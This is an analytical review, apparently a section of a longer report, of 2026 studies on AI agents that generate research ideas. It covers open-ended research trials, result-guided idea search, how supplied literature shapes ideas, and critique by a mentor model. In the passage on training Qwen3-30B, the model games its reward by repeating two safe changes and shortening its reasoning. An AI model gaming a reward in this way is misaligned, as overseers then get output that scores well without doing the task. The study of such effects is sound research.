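Tasks with a numerical target leave out much of research, such as deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models take on. The other was how to detect that the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

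The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, more money for computing hardware, and full web access. The paper on personas received 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers criticized the choice of data and experiments, the reasoning, and the writing.

Both reviewers found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own initial approaches. The bigger problem was that the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as a test failed. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model could reveal the change. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called the step from a few failed signals to this conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed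 the other paper, noticed that each time its agent gave up a hypothesis, the next one was more limited and duller.

While they worked, the agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished document. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but they never went back to look for a new approach.

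This doesn't quite fit the second bottleneck as Lei and colleagues describe it, because the agents had a list of the basic faults but did not act on the important ones. This may be partly because the list mixed serious objections with many minor ones. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, since both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

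The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults on rented machines without help, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first setup had held the agents back. Sol found a real dataset in which the data shifted to a new pattern, which was better than the mostly artificial shifts used in the first run. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mainly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Sol's paper again made no new contribution.

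Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which made them expert judges but perhaps less open to a different approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Some members of the core team are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the design.

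Blind peer review would avoid some of these problems, but it has its own. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted. Kirgis and colleagues have published their reviews so that other experts can judge for themselves.

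They could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch AI's test, they may explain part of Fable's poor result there.

### Using results to find the next idea

The agents in these tests could decide for themselves how to learn from their experiments. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead built the feedback into the system. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, they describe a program that turns ideas into code, runs the code on many chips in parallel and returns a score for each idea.

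Their search starts with a batch of 50 or 80 ideas from a language model. In the next round, half of the new ideas are variations on earlier ones that beat the starting method, and the other half must differ from what the model has already tried. Later rounds contain more variations and fewer new directions. After ten rounds with models from 2025, the best results were as follows:

| Task | Starting method | Search guided by results | Best human result |
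|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to solve mathematics problems (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Train a small language model to a set standard (time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Not all of these large gains over the starting methods came from feedback. In a separate experiment on the mathematics task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 50 ideas without seeing any results, and the best reached 60.4%. Trying many ideas and keeping the best can therefore produce more than half of the improvement.

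Feedback mattered more on the other task, where Si and colleagues guided the search by the trained model's prediction error after 25 minutes of training. The starting method had an error of 3.255. The best of 50 ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 without feedback lowered it to 3.237, and the full search with Claude Opus 4.5 lowered it to 3.141. Part of that difference comes from trying more ideas, but in a test with GPT-5, the search also clearly beat sampling without feedback when both produced 240 ideas.

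The human results come from different kinds of competition. The 68.8% is the best result from students in a Stanford course, and a lead of 0.6 points over it is small. The 2.1 minutes is the record in a public contest where entrants can build on all earlier entries. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes the contest as a record of cumulative human effort and reports that Muon, a new training algorithm contributed in October 2024, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes by itself.

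The winning entry on the mathematics task also wasn't very new. Sonnet found that a simpler version of the standard training method worked better on this task, then tuned its settings carefully. The essay gives a similar example from January 2026, when the system TTT-Discover made a piece of chip software over 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". Feedback from experiments seems particularly useful for this kind of refinement.

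Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning methods also work on larger models or other data. The AI company Prime Intellect, which ran 18 models on a related speed contest, is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would be useful in real training. In Si and colleagues' search, only Opus kept finding better methods as the rounds went on, while the other two models quickly ran out of improvements.

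Training a model on the results caused a worse problem. Si and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-30B, an open model, for each idea according to its score, with zero for ideas that failed to run. On the mathematics task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best ideas did not improve. On the other task, the model learned to repeat two simple changes that almost always ran. These two changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were more likely to fail, so the model also learned to shorten its reasoning.

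An idea that scores zero in this setup isn't necessarily bad. On the mathematics task, the code for Sonnet's ideas ran 84% of the time when Sonnet wrote it, but only 42% of the time when GPT-5 did. Feasibility here depended heavily on which model wrote the code, so a reward based on feasibility can steer a model away from ambitious ideas that a better programmer could have tested.

A score also leaves out the reason for a result. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traces how researchers changed their ideas during eight real projects. In one, the researchers wanted a system that could turn tables into sentences after training on only a few hundred examples. Their first system copied values from the tables reasonably well but wrote ungrammatical text around them. They concluded that copying is easy to learn from a few examples but grammar is not, so they kept the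 copying part and replaced the rest with a model that had already learned to write from much more text.

A system that had only a low score might also have thought of using such a model, but it would have had no reason to keep the copying part. Li and Chen compared 35 research agents and found that none records each change to an idea together with the evidence that prompted it and the reasoning that links the two. Several use experimental results to produce new ideas, but they usually store only a score or a summary. The human cases all come from published work, so we can't tell from them how often the same kind of careful diagnosis fails.

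Ideas that have been carried out do not always look better on paper than untested ones. Li and Chen had a judge compare 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them, without telling it which was which. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten of the pairs, and giving it access to the literature did not prevent this. Nobody has tried those rewrites, so some may be better ideas.

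## Experiments on the first bottleneck: what the supplied literature does

Testing whether better literature leads to better ideas requires changing only the literature a model is given. Three separate limits could cause weak grounding. The model may not have retained a paper from its training, the paper may be in the context window but have little influence on the idea, or it may not fit into the window, which is the only one of these limits that a larger window helps with.

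### How much literature fits

Suppose an abstract takes 250 tokens and a full paper takes 12,000. The table shows how far a million-token window would go, ignoring the space needed for instructions and the answer:

| | Abstracts | Full papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number that fit in the window | 4,000 | 83 |
| Tokens for 2,000 papers on one topic | 0.5 million | 24 million |
| Tokens for a field of 24,836 papers | 6.2 million | 298 million |

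The field in the last row consists of 24,836 real machine learning papers that appeared between 1 January and 23 July 2026. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues collected them for *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, taking up to 2,000 papers on each of 15 topics.

The least certain assumption is the length of a paper. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 180 AI papers, which averaged 16,336 tokens including references and appendices. At that length, the context window holds only 61 papers, and the whole field's papers total about 406 million tokens.

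Wang and Luan are right that no current context window holds the full literature of a field. But the abstracts of the 2,000 most relevant recent papers on a topic would fill only half of a one-million-token window. Many systems supply just a handful of abstracts, so lack of space can't explain any poor ideas they produce.

### How well models use long inputs

A paper that fits in the context window may still have little effect. Wang and Luan cite evidence from 2023 that models lose track of the middle of a long text, known as "lost in the middle". Models have changed a great deal since then, but they still did worse on long inputs in tests from 2026.

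*ATLAS* (2026) tests 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, each doubling of input length lowered most models' scores by roughly the same number of points. Beyond that, the models' scores diverged sharply, and some dropped abruptly. Reasoning models scored higher on average at every length and lost a smaller share of their score as inputs grew.

The task in *CorpusQA* (2026) is closer to a literature review, because the questions concern a whole collection of documents. With 128,000 tokens of text, GPT-5 scored 82.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2. With a million tokens, the best of the three models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 50.7.

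More text can also lead to more false statements. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents, and the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most models also invented answers more often when asked about things not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. One of the 26 models lost no accuracy, so the decline isn't inevitable.

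Performance on long inputs also depends on how hard the task is. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several models did well on the easier versions of the tasks, but scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder.

These tests don't involve research ideas, and newer versions of the models tested may do better. The results still suggest that filling the context window with papers is risky. Finding a gap that hundreds of papers share is probably one of the harder tasks for a model working from a long input.

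### 45,000 ideas from eight abstracts at a time

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of literature more directly. Ten open-weight models wrote 45,000 ideas on the 15 topics. Every model received the same instructions, and only the set of papers varied. In most cases the model received the titles and abstracts of eight papers, and in the rest it received no literature.

They compared five ways of choosing the eight papers, most of them based on existing idea-generating systems:

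| Strategy | How it chooses eight papers |
|---|---|
| Similarity | Picks them at random from the 100 papers closest in meaning to the topic. |
| Citations | Picks them at random from the 100 most cited papers on the topic, as the system ResearchAgent favours influential work. |
| Shared concepts | Starts with the papers closest to the topic, adds papers that share methods, tasks or datasets with them and papers often cited alongside them, then picks from eight different clusters. This is adapted from the system SciPIP. |
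| Core paper | Takes one central paper and up to seven of its references, also following ResearchAgent. |
| Chain | Builds two chains of up to four papers by following references back in time and citations forward, as in the system Chain of Ideas. |

For each topic and strategy, every model received ten sets of papers and wrote five ideas from each set. Each model also wrote 50 ideas per topic without any literature, for a total of 4,500 ideas per model. The main results are for four 2025 models (versions of Qwen, Gemma, Nemotron and GLM) released before any of the papers in the collection. The models could not have memorized these papers, so any effect had to come from the text in the context window.

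Wang and colleagues measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between every pair of ideas. Five ideas from the same eight papers were 5.6 to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written without literature. But when they pooled the ideas from all ten sets, the ideas from four of the five strategies were 10.2 to 18.1% more diverse than those written without literature. Ideas from the chain strategy, whose ten sets were the most similar to one another, were about as diverse as those written without literature.

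A model's ideas therefore tend to stay close to the papers it is given, and different sets of papers lead to different ideas. Changing the papers between attempts gives a wider range of ideas than asking again with the same papers, which mostly produces variations. This may be part of the reason Si and colleagues' system, which drew all its papers on a topic from one small pool, ran out of new ideas.

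### Little effect on quality

Literature had much less effect on the quality of individual ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each idea from 1 to 10 on validity, feasibility, significance and clarity. Ideas generated without literature averaged 5.83, and those from the five literature strategies averaged between 5.72 and 5.91. With literature, average significance rose from 7.05 to between 7.13 and 7.29, but feasibility fell from 6.06 to between 5.47 and 5.84. Perhaps recent papers lead a model to choose more ambitious problems without showing it how to keep the project manageable.

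Novelty also changed little when a judge searched the web for earlier work. No strategy was consistently best, and effects differed by topic. In reinforcement learning, all five strategies raised diversity and lowered quality, while in applications to science and cognition they all lowered diversity and raised quality.

On a sample of 20 ideas, the quality scores correlated at only 0.31 with the average rating of three doctoral students, although the students also agreed only moderately with one another (0.50). The judge also did not check each claim against its source, so literature could have prevented false statements without raising the scores. The experiment is therefore a better test of how papers shape ideas than of whether they make those ideas accurate.

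An older experiment found a clearer benefit, but not all of it came from relevant papers. Baek, Jauhar and colleagues (2024), in *ResearchAgent*, started from a core paper and added its most relevant references, along with concepts that often appear together in the literature. In a removal test, GPT-4 both wrote the ideas and scored them from 1 to 5:

| What the model received besides the core paper | Problem | Method | Experiment |
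|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant references and concepts | 4.52 | 4.28 | 4.18 |
| Random references, relevant concepts | 4.35 | 4.16 | 4.02 |
| No references, relevant concepts | 4.26 | 4.08 | 3.97 |
| Neither | 4.20 | 4.03 | 3.92 |

Relevant references raised the score for the problem by 0.26 points, and random ones raised it by 0.09. Across the three parts of an idea, random references produced roughly a quarter to two fifths of the gain from relevant ones. Baek and colleagues suggest that the model can filter out noise and still find something useful. Alternatively, any extra material may make a proposal sound more specific, and a judge may reward this even if the material has little to do with the problem.

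### Which papers an idea depends on

A model given eight papers may not use all of them. To measure this, Wang and colleagues removed one paper at a time from the input and ran the model over the same finished idea again, without letting it write a new one. They recorded how the model's predictions changed at each token.

Suppose that with all eight papers in the window, the model gives the next word an 80% chance of being "graph" and a 20% chance of being "tree". Without paper 3, both chances are 50%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence turns this difference into a number from 0, for identical predictions, to 1, for predictions with nothing in common. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

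JS(P, Q) = ½ · sum of P · log₂(P/M) + ½ · sum of Q · log₂(Q/M)

Here M is 65% and 35%, and the result is about 0.07. Paper 3's score for one part of an idea, such as the motivation, is the average of these values over all the tokens in that part. Its share is that score divided by the total for all eight papers.

In one idea, a paper about language models and theories of grammar accounted for 69.5% of the motivation. Another paper, on analysing a model's internal activity, accounted for 69.6% of the core idea and 84.8% of the approach. The other six papers contributed little to any of these parts.

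In 39.5% of ideas, the same paper contributed the largest share of the motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. In 79.3%, one or two papers were the largest contributors to all four parts. This would happen only about 10% of the time if the largest contributor to each part were random. Some concentration is natural and even desirable because the parts of an idea belong together, but at least six of the eight supplied papers were usually not the largest contributor to any part.

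Two ideas from the same set also had the same leading paper for a given part in about 39 to 43% of cases, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. Sets in which the leading paper varied more had more diverse ideas, with a correlation of 0.70. Wang and colleagues have not tested whether deliberately shifting a model's attention to other papers would make its ideas more diverse.

A paper's position affected its influence, even with only eight papers in the input. An equal share would be 12.5%, but after Wang and colleagues shuffled the order, the paper shown first still received 21.7 to 34.5%, depending on the model. No other position received more than 16.4%. Longer abstracts also had more influence, but a paper's relevance to the topic had no clear effect of its own. A system that always puts the most cited or most similar paper first may therefore unintentionally give it extra weight.

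The models use the supplied abstracts unevenly. A larger context window would not fix this, because eight abstracts take only about 2,000 tokens, or 0.2% of a million-token window. Adding more papers could leave even more of them unused.

Being the leading paper can mean little, as in one idea where the top two papers had shares of 36.73% and 36.63%. The scores also can't prove where an idea came from, since a model may have learned the same method in training. They correlated at 0.45 with human ratings of each paper's contribution, while the human raters correlated with one another at only 0.36. When Wang and colleagues later asked the models to name their sources, the models included the leading paper for 78% of the parts. This fell to 53% when the source list came from another idea based on the same papers, so the scores do reflect something specific to each idea.

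### Newer models and closed models

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 2026 model from each of the four families, using the same topics and papers. In 2025, ideas generated with literature had been slightly more diverse overall than ideas generated without it (by 0.015 in average distance), but in 2026 they were less diverse by the same amount. Most of this change came from the ideas generated without literature, which had become more diverse.

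Literature's effect on quality changed in the other direction. It lowered the average score by 0.17 points with the 2025 models but raised it by 0.08 with the 2026 ones, because scores fell by 0.34 for ideas without literature and by only 0.09 for ideas with it. Most of the change came from the Qwen and GLM families, while Gemma's quality gap hardly moved. Four pairs of fairly small models are weak evidence of a general trend, but the results suggest that advice about retrieval can become outdated within a year.

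Reasoning did not solve the problem either. When Wang and colleagues switched it on in the 2026 models, average quality rose from 5.7 to 6.0, but ideas generated from the same eight papers were still 17 to 25% less diverse than ideas generated without literature. The ideas also looked newer when compared with the eight papers, but not when the judge searched more widely. The wider search covered only two topics.

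The study also includes three closed models, all from their developers' cheaper ranges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. These models did not need literature to score well:

| Model | Quality without literature | Quality with literature, by strategy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.17 | 6.94–7.13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 6.33 | 5.99–6.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.25 | 6.18–6.33 |

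For all three models, ideas from the same papers were again less diverse than ideas without literature. Luna's high quality scores may be partly due to the judge, which was another GPT-5.6 model. With the shared-concepts strategy, pooling ideas from different sets added diversity for the open models but almost none for these three. This looks odd, and Wang and colleagues don't comment on it, but it could happen if the sets were nearly identical.

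### What Wang and Luan did not measure

These results are hard to reconcile with Wang and Luan's view that context is the fundamental limit on ideation. Wang and Luan support that view with older research on long inputs and the size of the literature. They don't present an experiment in which a larger or better-filled context window produced better ideas.

Wang and Luan's system, PARNESS, splits the work among six roles, including one that looks for links between fields and one that looks for failures. Each role receives a different selection from a stored knowledge graph. Wang and Luan write that this covers a wider range of starting points than a single model would with the same number of tokens, but they "have not yet measured this rigorously".

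The PARNESS paper also acknowledges that it does not compare the system with rivals, have people evaluate the system's papers, remove individual roles to see what each contributes, or test whether knowledge from earlier runs improves later ones. Its test runs only show that the program works from start to finish.

The one complete published example is not encouraging. The system used the stored literature to propose a new way to choose the design of a neural network that predicts the properties of molecules. It borrowed the constraint 1/p + 1/q = 1 from one paper and applied it to choices such as whether the network should add or average its inputs. The proposal gives no reason why such choices should obey this constraint.

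The system then ran the experiment. Its method was 21 times faster than a random search, but the design it found had an 18% larger error than the best one from the random search. There were only 36 possible designs, so a researcher could have tried them all. Each part of the idea came from a real paper, but the link between the parts was shallow.

### Condensing a field before the model reads it

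If space and attention are both limited, one remedy is to give the model shorter, more useful text. Liu, Yang and colleagues built InsightPro to do this. It condenses 256,227 AI papers from 2016 to 2026 into 53,301 "insights" and 51,858 "problems". An insight states a finding, why it holds and under what conditions. A problem describes an obstacle that existing methods have not overcome. Each entry links to the papers behind it, so a model can check the details.

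The collection includes 1,063 papers on knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Their full text would take about 15.9 million tokens, 137 times as many as the 116,331 tokens for the 366 insights and problems. Even the largest of the 38 fields used in the tests fits in a quarter of a one-million-token window. But Liu, Yang and colleagues did not build the entries from the full text of every paper, and a summary can lose the detail that a new idea depends on.

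A model using InsightPro picks an important problem, looks for insights from the same field or another that might solve it, and works out a mechanism. It must then search for earlier work using at least three different descriptions of the idea. In a larger version, six copies of the model each propose five ideas and discuss them, and a separate selector chooses the best five.

Liu, Yang and colleagues compared this with a system that retrieves papers from the same sources and writes one idea from them. The table gives averages over four generating models and two judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5:

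| Criterion | Retrieved papers | InsightPro, single model |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Importance of the problem (1–5) | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Soundness (1–5) | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Conceptual novelty (0–5) | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Novelty compared with the literature (0–100) | 43.4 | 50.2 |

The ideas addressed more important problems and seemed newer, but they were no sounder. Soundness is the criterion closest to grounding, because it covers whether the assumptions and the method make sense. But the judges may not measure it well, because its score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 when a model expanded InsightPro's short proposals into longer plans without changing the central idea. The score for novelty compared with the literature also rose, by almost three points out of 100.

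The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of condensed knowledge, because InsightPro's model also received detailed instructions for choosing problems, developing several candidates and checking them against earlier work. Liu, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that any of these could explain the gains. As a better test, they propose giving the model ordinary summaries of the same papers at the same length.

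A back-test gave similar results. Models received only the literature available before each of 69 target papers and could propose up to ten ideas per task. Astra judged that the single-model version of InsightPro found the right general direction for 75% of the targets, compared with 48% for retrieved papers. It reached the paper's key mechanism, or something close to it, for 19%, compared with 11%. Opus, the stricter judge, put the mechanism figures at 7% and 8%, which removes the advantage. Condensed literature therefore seems to help a model more with finding a worthwhile problem than with solving it. Some of the target papers may also have been in the models' training data.

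### Dividing the search among agents

Another remedy is to spread the reading over several context windows. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, start with a problem that existing methods fail to solve and divide the work among specialized agents:

1. A gap finder reads closely related papers and identifies the weakness that they share.
2. An innovator looks for a similar difficulty in other fields and adapts a mechanism that solved it there.
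3. A report writer turns the result into a full proposal.

A coordinating agent decides which of the other agents works next and can send the process back to an earlier step. None of these agents has to hold many full papers in context at once. When one needs a detail from a paper, it sends a question to a separate paper reader, which opens the full text in its own context window and returns only the answer.

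The cross-field search relies on a database of 2.77 million ideas, each split into a problem, a challenge, a gap, an intuition and a proposal. A model can therefore search for similar difficulties in fields that share little vocabulary. For example, web search engines save time by quickly finding a set of candidates and ranking only those with a slower, more careful method. A recommendation system that has to choose among millions of products can use the same approach.

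Liu, Tao and colleagues also trained the three main agents. The reward depended on the quality of each agent's output, its agreement with what the authors of a real paper had done, and the overlap between their citations. They then tested the system on 277 machine learning papers from 2026, giving it the problem and only older literature. An LLM judge scored the proposals from 0 to 100:

| | IdeaScientist (trained Qwen3.6-27B) | DeepScientist (Qwen3.6-27B) | Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.8) |
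|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty compared with all literature | 67.3 | 57.6 | 68.3 |
| Novelty compared with literature before 2026 | 68.3 | 58.5 | 70.4 |
| Novelty compared with the same field | 70.9 | 15.2 | 17.0 |
| Proposal quality | 80.4 | 77.5 | 85.5 |
| Overall | 74.6 | 60.6 | 68.7 |

Liu, Tao and colleagues emphasize that their system, running on a small open model, beat Anthropic's general-purpose agent Claude Code running on a much stronger one. But without the row for novelty compared with the same field, Claude Code would be about three points ahead, and their system's lead over DeepScientist, the strongest rival on the same small model, would shrink from 14 points to about six.

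The same-field scores are also hard to interpret. A field's papers are part of all literature, so an idea that is new compared with all literature should be at least as new compared with its own field. But Claude Code's ideas scored 68.3 against all literature and 17.0 against their own field, which suggests that the two scales differ and that averaging them is questionable. The same-field measure also favours IdeaScientist's approach, because a mechanism borrowed from elsewhere will be hard to derive from the field's own papers.

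An ablation confirms this. When the innovator could search other fields as well as its own, its novelty score relative to the same field rose from 36.3 to 67.0, but its score relative to all literature rose by only 5.3 points. In the strictest test, a model first derived its own solutions from closely related work, and the judge then scored how far the proposal differed from them. Cross-field search raised that score only from 33.5 to 35.7. Searching other fields probably does bring in unfamiliar mechanisms, but a model could have found many of them anyway.

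In blind comparisons on 50 of the test papers, two annotators also chose IdeaScientist's proposals significantly more often than those of every rival using the same model, except DeepScientist. The trained version did not clearly beat the untrained one, and training had added only about one point to the overall score. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the system divides the work and searches the literature.

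Liu, Yang and colleagues later compared InsightPro with other systems, including IdeaScientist, and ran those systems on GPT-6 Astra. IdeaScientist had its own paper library but not its trained agents, which are versions of Qwen. Averaged over the two judges, it scored 53 for novelty compared with the literature and 74 for proposal quality. ResearchAgent, whose design dates from 2024, scored 57 and 79. The larger version of InsightPro scored 59 and 79, so with a strong model, two years of new designs made little difference on these two measures. The comparison did not include novelty compared with the same field, where IdeaScientist's lead had been largest.

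## Experiments on the second bottleneck: whether a model can find faults in an idea

In these experiments, better literature led to ideas that were somewhat newer and addressed more important problems, but were not noticeably sounder. A system therefore still depends on its review step to catch wrong assumptions and missing steps. The second bottleneck Lei and colleagues propose is that models are bad at finding such faults in their own ideas.

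### Why a model might defend its own idea

When a model reviews an idea it has just written, its context includes the idea and the arguments for it. In most human writing, the sentences after a confident proposal develop or defend it, so the model is more likely to sharpen the wording or add a baseline than to withdraw the central assumption.

Suppose a proposal to adapt a model's answers to people's social background relies on a dataset that does not record anyone's background. A model reviewing the proposal could improve the text by defining the metric more precisely, adding a comparison and listing some limitations, yet fail to check where the background labels come from, leaving the project impossible to carry out.

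A simpler explanation for the same failure is that the model does not know what the dataset contains. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show a model the same flawed proposals, sometimes as its own work and sometimes as someone else's. If confirmation bias is the cause, the model should find more faults when the proposals are presented as someone else's. If it lacks knowledge, it should find equally many either way. A separate critic would be the remedy for bias, but it would have to be better informed to make up for missing knowledge.

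Lei and colleagues take the claim from earlier work and do not run this test themselves. Their main source is a 2023 paper by Liang and colleagues, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. The paper argues that once a model has settled on an answer, it has trouble producing new thoughts or correcting itself, and it proposes debate between several models as a remedy. Its experiments were on translation and arithmetic puzzles, not research ideas, and it came out before reasoning models.

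There is little evidence on whether reasoning models, which can reconsider an answer before giving it, do better with research ideas. When Lei and colleagues ran their system on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, an LLM judge scored its ideas lower on novelty, experiments and motivation than those from the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. Lei and colleagues think R1 planned all its searches before seeing any results, which would be a problem with tool use, not self-criticism. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents running on the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 received long lists of faults from AI reviewers and responded by making smaller claims instead of looking for a new approach. So a model may need help acting on a serious fault as well as noticing it.

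### A graph of problems and a mentor who asks questions

MotivGraph-SoIQ, the system that Lei and colleagues built, works in six steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3 reads machine learning papers and extracts sets of three linked entries: a general problem, a specific challenge within it, and a solution. This produces 12,137 problems, 31,158 challenges and 25,515 solutions.
2. The system groups similar problems under more general ones, and does the same for challenges, which adds 7,089 broader entries to the graph. For example, translation for Indigenous languages with little available text could go under machine translation.
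3. A model in the role of a researcher explores its topic. It can search the graph, follow the links from one entry to its neighbours, and look up papers on Semantic Scholar.
4. The researcher model draws random entries from the graph and tries to apply them to the topic.
5. A model in the role of a mentor questions the draft over several rounds, concentrating each time on its novelty, its feasibility or the reasoning behind it. The researcher model answers, searches again if it needs to, and revises the idea.
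6. The mentor accepts or rejects the result, and the system discards rejected ideas.

The fourth step is a risky way to find ideas. In an example from the researcher model's instructions, about detecting the structure of buildings, a random entry on spatial modelling leads to a standard type of image-recognition network. The resulting idea is to use that network on buildings, and the only reason for it is that nobody seems to have done so. Models already propose this kind of bridge between existing lines of work too often.

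The mentor's questions are aimed at this weakness. Its instructions describe it as a "strict, mean and learned PhD supervisor" with broad knowledge but only a partial grasp of the student's field. They include a warning that students often combine components arbitrarily, and suggestions to ask why a component helps with the problem, why nobody uses the method already, and where the data will come from. Asking about the data source would expose the missing labels in the example above.

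Lei and colleagues describe the mentor as a Socratic questioner that offers no solutions. But its instructions allow it to suggest revisions, so some of its effect may come from ordinary advice. Lei and colleagues also instruct the mentor to ignore computing resources, so it doesn't check for one of the practical faults that reviewers found in the 2024 ideas.

### Taking the parts away

To find out what each part contributes, Lei and colleagues removed the graph, the mentor or both, and had people rate the resulting ideas. Without the mentor, the researcher model revised its idea by itself, as in ordinary self-review. Without the graph, it received text from the same papers instead, so it still had literature to work with. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the ideas in every version:

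| Version | Novelty | Experiment | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6.45 | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| No mentor | 5.70 | 5.50 | 5.70 |
| No graph | 5.70 | 6.15 | 5.70 |
| Neither | 5.65 | 5.70 | 5.90 |

Adding only the graph or only the mentor raises the novelty score by 0.05 points over the version with neither, while adding both raises it by 0.80. For motivation, either part alone lowers the score by 0.20 points, but the two together raise it by 0.80. The mentor alone raises the experiment plan's score by 0.45 points.

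If the results are taken at face value, the graph and the mentor depend on each other. The graph's random entries may produce unusual combinations, many of them arbitrary. The mentor then makes the researcher model justify or change them. Without the graph, the mentor mostly has conventional ideas to question. Lei and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their LLM judge scored the system lower with only the graph than with neither part. But if a model's defence of its own ideas were the main obstacle, the mentor should have helped on all three measures even without the graph.

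These differences are less certain than they look in the table. Lei and colleagues do not report how many people rated the ideas, how many topics they covered, or any margin of error. Every score is a multiple of 0.05, which is consistent with averaging 20 whole-number ratings per version. If there were 20 ratings with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, each score would have a standard error of 1.5/√20, or about 0.34, and the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 0.47.

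Novelty fell by 0.75 points without the mentor, but by this rough estimate that is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. The evidence that the parts work much better together is weaker still, at about one standard error, because it depends on all four novelty scores. The most convincing result is that the experiment score fell by 1.20 points without the mentor, which is about 2.5 standard errors. The true uncertainty would be smaller if the same people rated every version on the same topics.

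Comparisons with other systems also make the removal test harder to interpret. Human raters gave the 2024 system by Si and colleagues, run on the same model, 6.40 for novelty and 6.65 for experiments, almost the same as MotivGraph-SoIQ. With 20 ratings, a lead of 0.05 is one extra point from one rater. But MotivGraph-SoIQ scored only 5.65 and 5.70 without its graph and mentor, which Si and colleagues' system also lacks. Removing parts from a system built around them may itself make the system worse, which would exaggerate what those parts add.

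The mentor also rejects weak ideas, which may raise the average score without improving any of them. Lei and colleagues found that an LLM judge's scores tended to rise with more discussion, but the best final scores went to ideas the mentor asked few questions about. A cleaner test would have people rate the same ideas before and after the mentor's questions, including the ideas it rejected.

Questioning does not reliably expose basic faults either. Lei and colleagues still found several in the system's proposal for measuring the security of AI agents. Besides the plan to remove components that depend on each other, the proposal relied on attacks made by substituting synonyms, adding typos and rewording text, whereas real attacks on such systems usually need much more careful design. A mentor with only a general knowledge of the field may not know this, which again suggests that faults are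 missed through ignorance as much as bias.

The method also seems to need a capable model. When it ran on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, an LLM judge scored its ideas 6.46 for novelty, compared with 7.14 for ideas from Si and colleagues' system on the same model. The small model searched too often or too rarely and had to drop parts of the conversation that no longer fit in its context window.

### A judge that preferred the system to published papers

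Lei and colleagues also scored the core ideas of papers accepted at ICLR 2025, which gives a useful check on their LLM judge:

| | LLM judge: system | LLM judge: published papers | People: system | People: published papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 8.39 | 6.97 | 6.45 | 7.08 |
| Experiment | 8.64 | 8.16 | 6.70 | 7.36 |
| Motivation | 8.70 | 7.81 | 6.70 | 8.05 |

The judge scored the system's ideas above those in the published papers on all three measures, while the human raters scored them below on all three. They disagreed most on motivation, where the judge put the system 0.89 points ahead and the human raters put it 1.35 points behind. Some raters may have recognized the published ideas and scored them generously, but that would not explain why the judge scored the system's ideas so highly.

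The judge was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Lei and colleagues had trained on reviews of ICLR papers. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a paper that reviewers had praised on some point than to one they had criticized on the same point. It did so 76% of the time for novelty, 66% for experiments, and 56% for motivation. Guessing would give 50%, so its motivation scores contain very little information, even about the kind of paper it learned from.

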